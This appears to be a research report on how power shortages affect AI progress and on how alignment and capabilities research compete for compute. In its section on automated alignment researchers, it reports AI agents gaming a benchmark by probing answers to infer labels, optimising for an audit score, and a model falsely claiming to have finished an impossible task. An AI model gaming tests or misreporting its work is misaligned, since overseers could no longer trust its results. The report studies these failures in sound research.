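In Britain, Nscale planned a £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, with Microsoft as the main tenant. Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026) reports that the site can't get power until the 2030s and that Microsoft has pulled out. Microsoft can rent capacity elsewhere in the meantime, so it may not have a backlog of work waiting when Loughton gets power.

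### Whether a shortage stores methods or prevents them

When computing power is scarce, companies have a strong reason to assign their best people and their automated researchers to software. Some of what they find might be of limited use until larger runs become possible. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) rejects one version of a proposed testing rule partly for this reason, arguing that delaying training creates an algorithmic overhang.

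Researchers could also keep increasing the scale of their tests for some time after their total computing supply stopped growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that, even if longer lead times slow investment in new computing, frontier developers could enlarge their training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a bigger share of their computing. A developer that did this early in a shortage would learn which methods improve with scale, and so would know what to try when more power arrived.

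But according to the same analysis, compute for the experiments that lead to new algorithms may become harder to get. If researchers discard every method that loses in small tests, the shortage slows software progress and leaves almost no overhang.

Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none, so history gives little support to the idea of a large overhang in AI. AI Impacts published a reply arguing that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by computing, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good objection for a ban on AI development, but a weaker one for a power shortage, because developers would use the better chips as they arrived.

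A long halt might leave developers unable to pay for the expansion when power arrives. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, and that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a period of scarce funding. A power shortage is less likely than a ban to cause one, since companies could still sell everything their existing sites produced, probably at higher prices. But investors might not pay for a fourfold expansion if models had barely improved for three years.

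A large algorithmic overhang looks less likely than a small one. In the reconstruction by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, only two algorithmic changes in eleven years clearly became more valuable with scale. At that rate, researchers would have a little over a 40% chance of finding at least one such change during a three-year shortage, even if the shortage didn't slow discovery. Automated researchers might find them more often, though they have yet to find one.

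Developers could settle much of this by taking a random sample of the methods they rejected after small runs and retesting them at ten or a hundred times the scale. If many of them work well at that scale, small tests miss a lot of valuable methods, and a shortage would prevent progress as well as postpone it. If researchers can instead use trends across small runs to predict which methods will work at larger scales, they could build up a stock of them during a shortage. Companies whose power has already risen in large steps, such as OpenAI, could also check whether their software efficiency jumped in the months after each new site opened.

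Public figures on unused chips would help with the hardware side. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power, with a category for idle capacity that includes new racks not yet in service.

### Why a six-week training delay may cost only days

Anthropic delayed a single input in November 2026, when it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and called it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

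The AI Futures Project, which developed the AI Futures Model, estimated that the delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. On that estimate, each day of delay to pretraining postpones those capabilities by little more than an hour and a half.

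The rest of Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is paused. Staff and existing models can keep designing experiments, improving data and training current models further. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they learned in the extra six weeks, so the resulting model should be better than one started in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might move the computing power to later stages of training. The AI Futures Project had already warned in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies could use a pause in training to generate data for later runs and would keep making their models cheaper to operate.

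The table compares this delay with the delays that the same group, or others using its model, have estimated for other restrictions. The estimates use different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Each new model waits 14 days before helping with AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 37 days to superintelligence |
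| Each new model waits 60 days | 126 days to superintelligence |
| Capabilities research gets at most 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The two figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). A 14-day wait sets superintelligence back far more than the six-week delay does because it applies to every generation of models, and each late improvement makes the next one later. Its effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these results depend on closely related modelling, so they don't independently confirm one another.

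An industry-wide power shortage would be much more like the 15% limit than the six-week delay. In that delay, Anthropic postponed one run but kept its chips, electricity and other research. A shortage would restrict training, experiments and automated researchers at the same time, and at every developer, so rivals couldn't make up for the lost progress.

In Larsen and Dean's sample accounts, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute, so limiting it to 15% of the company's compute leaves a little under a quarter of the original amount. Similarly, the developer in the worked example ends year three with a quarter of the power it would have had under steady growth. Its lag of about 11 months is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, but this is partly a coincidence, because their limit takes effect immediately while the shortage builds up over three years. Anthropic can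 also choose when to end its delay, using chips that already have power, whereas a shortage lasts until builders have connected the new sites.

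## Whether advanced AI could expand its own electricity supply

A developer can deploy a software improvement in days or weeks, and a newly trained model in about three months. A data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, a large gas turbine ordered today takes about five years to arrive, and a new transmission line often takes seven to ten years. If software efficiency doubles every six months, it improves about a thousandfold in the five years it takes to get a turbine. Even if it doubles only once a year, it improves 32-fold.

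New power supply takes years to build, so a fast software intelligence explosion would run almost entirely on the supply that existed when it began. New supply matters more if the software feedback loop is weak, because progress would then be slow enough for construction to finish along the way.

AI can shorten those years only where the delay comes from thinking. If a share f of a project's schedule is design, analysis and paperwork, and AI does that part k times as fast, then

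new time = old time × (1 − f + f/k).

A seven-year grid connection that includes one year of studies still takes six years if the studies take no time at all.

| Route | Time today | What AI could speed up | What sets the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting load at peak hours | Weeks for software, about two years for a new site | Scheduling of computing, grid studies | Regulators' rules, building the site |
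| On-site gas | Months for portable turbines, five years for large ones | Plant design, permit applications | Turbine factories, skilled labour |
| Solar with batteries | Perhaps two years at 100 MW | Layout, control of batteries and computing | Land, installers, transformers at larger sites |
| New grid connection | 3–7 years | Grid studies, choice of upgrades | Lines, transformers, local consent |
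| New nuclear plant | A decade or more | Design checks, licence documents | Licensing decisions, construction |
| Computing in orbit | Not yet available at this scale | Satellite design | Rockets, satellite factories |

### Using the grid outside peak hours

Utilities size their grids for the few hours of highest demand, which leaves spare capacity most of the time. Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* estimates that data centres could free up 76 GW on the existing US grid if they gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown. Utility Dive reports that the cuts would fall in 85 hours of the year, so the average cut would be about a quarter of the load. Each would last two hours on average, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Data centers could unlock 76GW of US grid capacity through optional curtailment*. Somewhat more frequent cuts would raise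 the potential to nearly 100 GW (Nicholas Institute, Duke University, 2026). But the estimates leave out the limits of transmission lines, so there may be much less spare capacity at any particular site.

Software can already cut data centres' power use by that much. Latitude Media's *A reality check on flexible data centers* (2026) describes a test at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, where software from the start-up Emerald AI reduced power use by 25% at peak times by coordinating groups of Nvidia chips. Emerald AI's chief executive points out that operators can install it in weeks, without new permits. Critics reply that a data centre can pause training but not its answers to customers, which now make up most of the work. Automated researchers would be easier to interrupt than customers, since a two-hour pause would lose only two hours of research.

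A new site also needs a grid connection. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) simulated six possible sites in the territory of one utility within PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. It found that a 500 MW data centre could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than usual. To do this, the data centre would have to rely on batteries, generators or reduced computing for 40 to 70 hours a year, and its owner would have to buy generating capacity directly instead of waiting for the utility to do so.

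Brancucci and colleagues, whose study Google funded, assume that PJM has no surplus generation and that a new power plant takes about five years there. A developer in a hurry must therefore buy capacity from projects already under way or install equipment on site. The first few developers could do this, but the number of unfinished plants to buy from is limited. In a smaller scheme that is further along, Aligned Data Centers expects to open an Oregon site two years early because it is installing a 31 MW battery that the local utility can use to reduce the site's demand at peak hours.

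Regulators decide how far such arrangements can spread. Texas already requires new equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect loads of 75 MW or more in an emergency. The University of Chicago describes a proposal to let data centres connect before network upgrades are complete if they make a binding promise to use less power when the grid is short of supply. In October, however, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads. It found that cutting off large loads without matching new generation would intrude on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). AI could draft a replacement plan quickly, but states, utilities and customers would still have to decide who loses power first.

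### Gas turbines

A developer without a grid connection can generate power on site by burning gas. xAI did this quickly with portable turbines, but gigawatt plants usually need large turbines. By July 2026, GE Vernova had a gas turbine backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) lists another 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW at Mitsubishi.

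The combined queue for gas turbines is 220 GW. The industry can make 60 to 70 GW a year, according to a Wood Mackenzie figure cited by the law firm Foley & Lardner, so the queue equals more than three years of output. It is still growing because annual demand has passed 100 GW, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

Designing the plant accounts for little of this wait. Foley & Lardner reports shortages of specialised workers and of parts for a turbine's hot section, where burning gas drives the blades. Siemens Energy already runs its factories around the clock, so there are no idle night shifts for better scheduling to fill. AI might find defects earlier or design blades that are easier to cast, but a manufacturer would still have to test new blades at length before selling them.

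Manufacturers also have reason to expand cautiously. Horton recalls that US companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then demand dried up. ABB, a leading maker of transformers, closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff. Even with a better forecast, a new factory might outlive the boom, but a rich customer could remove that risk by guaranteeing to buy the factory's output for ten years. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy's customers are already willing to pay extra for faster delivery, but this only moves some customers ahead of others unless the company spends the money on new factories.

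### Solar panels and batteries

Factories can make solar panels and batteries much faster than turbines. In a sunny place, panels average about a quarter of their rated output, so supplying 1 GW day and night would take at least 4 GW of panels, which would occupy around 100 square kilometres. It would also take roughly 16 GWh of batteries to cover sixteen hours of weak or no sun.

Supporters of private solar networks argue that they could scale quickly, as does the white paper *Offgrid AI*. Horton agrees for data centres of about 100 MW but not for gigawatt sites, because any large electrical network needs high-voltage transformers, which take as long to arrive as large turbines.

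A gigawatt site may not need a single electrical network. Ten separate 100 MW networks could power ten buildings joined only by data cables, and software could move work from buildings with low batteries to those with full ones. AI would help design and run such a site. The developer would still need land, several thousand installers and local permission, which is getting harder to get. New York State placed a moratorium on new data centres in July.

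### New grid connections

US data centres wait three to seven years for a conventional grid connection. Utilities can sometimes replace the wires on an existing line in two or three years, much sooner than they can build a new one. All six sites that Brancucci and colleagues studied faced a shortage of generation, and four also had too little transmission capacity. A site that lacks both cannot open until the slower remedy is complete, so speeding up only the other does not help it open sooner.

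The best measured time saving from automation is in grid studies, in which engineers simulate how the network would behave with a new plant or load before approving its connection. In 2025 David Rosner, a member of FERC, wrote that software from Pearl Street Technologies had taken ten days to reproduce a first round of studies that took the Midwest's grid operator nearly two years, with largely similar results. The software was a specialised simulation tool, not a general AI system, and it repeated work that engineers had already finished.

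Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposes to study requests from power plants and large loads together in a single one-year review. If software cut that review to ten days, customers would get answers almost a year sooner, but major transmission upgrades would still take the five to seven years that Brancucci and colleagues allow for them.

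AI might save more time by finding a different solution than by studying the obvious one faster. It could search thousands of combinations of sites, batteries and small upgrades and find one that doesn't need a new power line. That might cut the project's wait from seven years to two or three.

### Nuclear power and computing in orbit

Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the most recent large reactors to open in the United States, took nearly four years to license and then about ten years to build. They opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and together supply a little over 2 GW. AI could prepare licence applications and check designs for errors that would force crews to redo finished work, which was a problem at Vogtle. Regulators would still have to judge the safety case, and crews would still have to pour the concrete and weld the pipes. Restarting a closed reactor is faster, but few closed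 reactors are fit to restart.

Data centres in orbit would avoid the grid and most local opposition. In a suitable orbit, panels receive sunlight almost all the time, at 1.36 kW per square metre. At 30% efficiency, generating 1 GW takes about 2.5 square kilometres of panels. The waste heat can leave only as radiation. A surface at 300 K emits at most 460 W per square metre from each side, so the radiators would cover at least another square kilometre.

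If a one-gigawatt data center in orbit produced 100 watts per kilogram of total mass, it would weigh 10,000 tonnes, and launching it would take 100 flights of a rocket that can lift 100 tonnes. AI could help engineers make the solar panels and radiators lighter. The pace of expansion would then depend on how many rockets and satellites factories could build, and owners would have to launch new satellites to use chips that do more computation per watt.

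### Robots that build power plants

Today's factories and workforce limit nearly all these routes, but AI that could control robots might expand both by having the robots build power plants, the factories that supply those plants, and more robots. Forethought reasons that twice as many robots can build twice as much, so growth should keep accelerating if robots also improve their own technology and raw materials don't run short.

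*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and industry reinvested everything it made. The growth rate would then depend on how quickly the whole set of industries could produce a copy of itself. The estimate uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the machines and buildings each industry holds.

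Binder found that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months, and without fossil fuels it would take closer to two years. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he discusses the same result, roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

These rates describe an economy that has already replaced its workers. The transition to that economy matters more for a power shortage, and Binder expects growth to be slower during it. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double once AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and another two to double again, because power plants need so much capital.

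Even the first doubling of national generation could greatly increase the electricity available for AI. All US data centres used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024, so doubling generation would add about 21 times what they used. The new factories would use much of that, but AI computing could still grow several times faster than the national supply.

Current robot production is a reason to doubt the timetable. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the average doubling time at about three years and projects that output will stay near current trends until new factories open. Most parts are plentiful, but suppliers of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, can support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times current output.

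Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years. Raising output from 17,000 a year to ten million takes about nine doublings, which is 28 years at the average pace. To do it in four years, manufacturers would have to double output every five months.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Binder, because today's robots can't do most jobs and few companies want them. By his arithmetic, a $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, so investors would invest heavily in new factories. But the early doublings would be the hardest, because the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce too.

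Binder also answers the objection that AI may be unable to automate everything. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers from all the other tasks could move to that one. This is a good reply about labour but not about political consent, because extra workers can't replace a county's permission for a power line. Binder expects builders to go to a state or country that will approve their projects, and Forethought also thinks China and the Gulf states may play a large part in an explosion of this kind. That would help the world's AI supply more than it would help a developer whose data centres are all in places that refuse approval.

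### The economic loop

AI companies can pay people to build power plants now, without waiting for robots. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes such spending in a wider economic loop, in which more capable AI raises output, the extra output pays for more research, and the research makes AI more capable. In a parallel technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive.

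Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

In the version by Cunningham and colleagues, the extra income pays for computing, and the condition for acceleration assumes that 1% more output makes the stock of computing grow 1% faster. A power cap breaks the loop at this step, because a developer whose site already uses all its available power cannot run additional chips there.

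If the power supply can grow slowly, the feedback loop still works, but with a long delay. Money spent on a large turbine in 2026 does not add computing until 2031. If each cycle took five years and doubled the power supply, power would grow only 15% a year. The forecast of a singularity in six years therefore looks doubtful during a power shortage, unless most of the acceleration comes from software. That forecast is based on trends from years when developers could usually find power for the chips they bought, and six years is only slightly longer than the wait for a turbine.

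### How large the supply could become

Physical limits on the supply are much further away. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. If that share rose to 10–30%, AI would have about 100 times as much power without any increase in total generation. Solar power on Earth might then raise the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold. Together, these two factors give a 300,000-fold increase, which is the basis for the five orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate for chip production. Capturing all the sun's output from space would increase the supply by a further factor of a billion.

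Much of the hundredfold increase has already happened. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in place at the end of 2025 would draw 30 GW at full load, almost 0.9% of the world's average electricity generation of about 3.5 TW. Reaching 10–30% would now require a 12- to 35-fold increase, which would take five to seven years at the recent growth rate of 1.64-fold a year. Without new power plants, AI would have to take that electricity from households and other industries.

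The factor of 3,000 is very generous. Even applied to today's electricity supply alone, it means about 10,000 TW, a ninth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Solar panels with 25% efficiency would have to cover nearly half the planet, including the oceans, to generate that much. Generating ten times today's electricity would take panels covering an area about the size of Turkey.

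## Alignment and capabilities research competing for the same power

Alignment research develops ways to make AI systems do what people intend and to check that they do. Capabilities research makes the systems more capable. Once AI does much of the research in both fields, they compete for the same capped supply of electricity.

### A model of two research fields

Suppose that a share s of a developer's research power goes to alignment. Let C be the ability of its best model, and M the most able model that its alignment methods can handle, measured on the same scale. They grow at

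growth of M = m × s^q

growth of C = c × (1 − s)^p.

Here m and c are the speeds the two fields would reach if each had all the research power, and the exponents q and p set how much extra power helps. Doubling the power makes research 52% faster with an exponent of 0.6, but only 15% faster with an exponent of 0.2. Alignment keeps pace if M grows at least as fast as C.

The value of q depends on how much of the work only people can do. If human checking has weight w in alignment research and the number of checkers is fixed, then q = λ × (1 − w), where λ is the exponent for parallel effort from the growth equation. The two examples below set λ to 0.6 for both fields and assume that automatic tests can check all capabilities research, so p is 0.6.

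In the first example, automatic tests can also check all alignment work, so q is 0.6. Alignment is the easier field, with m four times c. In the second example, q is 0.2 because human checking has a weight of two-thirds, and m is half of c. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. The table gives the growth of M divided by the growth of C.

| Share of research power for alignment | Easy to check | Hard to check |
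|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 1.74 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 0.66 |
| 75% | 7.73 | 1.08 |

In the first example, alignment research needs only 9% of the power to keep pace with capabilities research. In the second, it needs 72%, and even with half of the power it advances only two-thirds as fast as capabilities research. Most of the benefit of giving alignment more power in the second example comes from slowing capabilities research. Raising alignment's share from 10% to 72% makes alignment research about 1.5 times as fast and halves the speed of capabilities research.

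The fields may also differ in how much they rely on experiments. Suppose that experiments have a weight of two-thirds in capabilities research, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, and one-third in alignment, and that automated researchers come to need a tenth as much power to run. Under the Cobb–Douglas rule, capabilities research speeds up 1.6-fold. Alignment speeds up 2.5-fold in the first example, and the share of power it needs falls from 9% to 4%. In the second example, it speeds up only 1.4-fold because people still have to check the results, and the share it needs rises from 72% to 78%. More efficient automated researchers could therefore either lower or raise the share that alignment needs.

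### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on a team of nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements as a guide. It stands in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more able than themselves. The measure of success was

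performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

A value of 0 means the strong student does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion, both small enough that each training run finished in under two hours. On a task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

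The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They worked about seven times as many hours as two people working eight hours a day for seven days, and they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose to work out the correct label. On a coding task, agents ran the programs instead of judging them with the weak model's help. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks.

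The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data it had not been developed on, while a second method failed on coding. When the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's own judgements well enough. Agents that were not assigned starting directions soon converged on a few similar ideas.

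In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. For all ten problems, the top method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

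Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The improvements may also have weakened other abilities. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the test for lost ability was too coarse to reject falls of that size.

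In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the score probably overstates how close the early version came to the released one. The early version had also received some alignment training beforehand. A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better.

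### Why work that is hard to check gains less

All these experiments had a score to improve, which much alignment research lacks. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the change worked. But an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a very capable model would do something disastrous once released can't find out by releasing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that researchers must therefore rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. People often get these judgements wrong and can pass their errors on to the agents they train.

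More agents produce more papers, but those papers may not add much certainty. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a model safe and all rest on the same assumption. Suppose that the model has a 50% chance of hiding its real aims and that each study has a 50% chance of missing this. If the studies are independent, ten clean results cut the chance of hidden aims to about 0.1%. But suppose the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case every study would miss the problem. The chance of hidden aims is then still about 9% after ten clean results, and a thousand more studies of the same kind would barely lower it.

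Agents also learn from human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. A large volume of papers puts reviewers under pressure to read faster. Bowkis and colleagues think these problems could make automated research less reliable than human research even if the agents have no wish to sabotage it. They cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts.

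There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have, so a fixed number of reviewers can still oversee more research than they could do themselves. And if agents found a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, people could use it to train agents for work that is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt existing methods of this sort, because splitting a hard judgement into parts leaves some parts still hard, and nobody knows how to recombine parts whose errors are related.

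### Whether alignment needs less power

Some alignment research needs very little power. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, and training them at half a chip-hour each takes about 800 chip-hours. At roughly 1.7 kW of site power per chip, that uses 1.4 MWh, which a 1 GW site uses in five seconds. This estimate excludes testing the methods and running the agents. Theoretical work needs no training runs at all.

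Rare failures in frontier models take much more energy to study. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears once in every thousand days of agent work, and researchers want to see it 30 times before they judge a method. They would need 30,000 agent-days, which take 70 to 160 MWh at the earlier estimate for a frontier model. Testing 150 methods this way would use all the power of a 1 GW site for 11 to 24 hours. Chen and colleagues expect this difference to grow. Harder failures may appear only during days of agent work, so observing them would take many long runs. Alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

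Experiments on small models can also give misleading results. Methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed in the weak-to-strong experiment because the models were too weak for them, though they might work on stronger ones. The failed trial on Sonnet 4 suggests that methods that work on weaker models can also fail on stronger ones. A developer could reasonably start by giving alignment a small share of its power, but would need to raise that share as its models became more capable and their failures harder to find.

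A lot of research advances both alignment and capabilities. A model that stops cheating on tasks is safer and more useful to customers, and a method for getting good work out of a strong model with weak supervision would also help capabilities researchers. The AI Futures Project assumes in one forecast that giving 25% of a company's compute to safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% used on them directly. If a fifth of alignment power likewise counts towards capabilities, the share needed hardly changes in the first example but rises from 72% to 87% in the second, because a large share there serves mainly to slow capabilities down.

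Capabilities research can help alignment by producing better automated alignment researchers. This helps most where the quality of their work can be tested.

### What developers have committed

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it created its Superalignment team and pledged it 20% of the compute the company had secured so far, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing six people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received it. Managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total use never came near 20%. Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that the team received around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned.

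One of Kahn's sources recalled that nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. After OpenAI's computing supply tripled two years in a row, a fifth of its 2023 supply would have been about 2% of the total by the end of 2025, unless the word "secured" in the pledge included capacity still on order. A pledge tied to a past stock of chips becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows, so it would keep its share much better under a strict power cap.

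The team did produce one important result, the December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong supervision. Wen and colleagues used the paper's method as a baseline. One of Kahn's sources thought the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

No leading developer is known to publish the share of its compute that currently goes to alignment. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, but those categories wouldn't show alignment's share either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead and finds that the proportion about safety has clearly fallen at Anthropic. That may only mean that Anthropic's product teams now publish more, and publication counts are weak evidence of how much power alignment research uses.

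In November 2026, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei announced the commitment as an experiment, along with the delay to the company's next pretraining run. Anthropic can still use the new model for alignment research during those two weeks.

But the wait doesn't reserve any power for alignment. Anthropic can keep the previous model doing capabilities research on the same chips, so alignment's share may not change. It is also hard to decide which research is "aimed at" capabilities, because so much work serves both aims. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level of ability, in which case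 the waits would add up to 84 days.

Amodei suggests that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If a developer released a new model every three months, a 90-day wait would in effect keep capabilities research one generation behind alignment research, which would give alignment a real advantage even without extra power.

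### Whether a cap buys time or squeezes alignment out

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down so that work on preventing risks has time to catch up with capabilities. A power cap slows both alignment and capabilities research, so it helps alignment catch up only if alignment depends less on power. In the hard-to-check example, if research power grew tenfold and the split stayed the same, capabilities research would become four times as fast and alignment research only 1.6 times as fast. A cap that prevented this growth would stop alignment from falling further behind. In the easy-to-check example, both fields would speed up equally, so a cap would give people more time to prepare but wouldn't change the balance.

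Companies may instead respond to scarcity by cutting alignment first. While supply grows, an alignment team can get more power without taking any from other teams, but under a cap it can't. In the model, a developer that raises alignment's share from 5% to 25% slows its capabilities research by 13%, and after a year it is about seven weeks behind a rival that stayed at 5%.

Some evidence supports this worry. OpenAI refused chips to its Superalignment team while its total supply was growing fast, so a tighter supply is unlikely to have led it to give the team more. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported on an assessment of nine companies in which protection against existential risk was the weakest category, though the institute behind the assessment has long campaigned on that risk. IFP, a US policy institute, also warns that competition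 may lead companies to put money into capabilities instead of better monitoring and control.

Both views can be right. A cap slows capabilities research whatever companies decide, but how much alignment gains from the extra time depends on the share of power they give it. In the hard-to-check example, a company that cut alignment from 20% to 5% of its research power would lower the ratio in the table from 0.41 to 0.28, losing much of what the cap had gained. The extra time may also be too short. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and does not believe that alignment is only a year or two from a solution, even with AI doing much of the research.

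### Proposals to reserve compute for safety

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal in August 2026. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, though they could give the safety share to outside non-profits instead. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities. The rule would apply to every US developer, so none would fall behind an American rival by obeying it.

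Companies could evade such a rule by calling capabilities research safety research. The AI Futures Project would let auditors check whether a company has published the results and most of the code, which is simpler than judging whether the research is about safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies may keep their best production methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter. The group suggests starting at about 5%, so that little is lost if companies misuse all of it, and raising the minimum once the rules work.

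These proportions would be enough even in the hard-to-check example. Suppose a company had been using half its compute for research. Safety's 25% is then half the old research power, and capabilities research gets the equivalent of a fifth, counting the spillover from safety work. Alignment would advance 1.14 times as fast as capabilities. It would be no faster than under an even split of the old research budget, so the whole improvement would come from moving power out of capabilities research and into serving customers, which would also bring in revenue.

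Most of the delay from a fixed percentage comes early, while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project concedes that a slowdown is worth more later, when models are more dangerous and can do better alignment research. IFP instead proposes that once automated research passes a set level of risk, the government encourage companies to move computing and staff from the riskiest work into safety research or wider use of existing AI. This avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless, but people would have to agree on the thresholds and measure risk quickly enough to keep up with progress.

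A trial could start before that argument is settled. The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot that reserves 5–20% of compute for safety. Companies in the pilot could get a first estimate of q by giving similar alignment projects different amounts of power and having outside experts grade the results without knowing how much each project received. Developers already have comparable figures for capabilities research, or could collect them from their own records, so they could calculate how large a share alignment needs.
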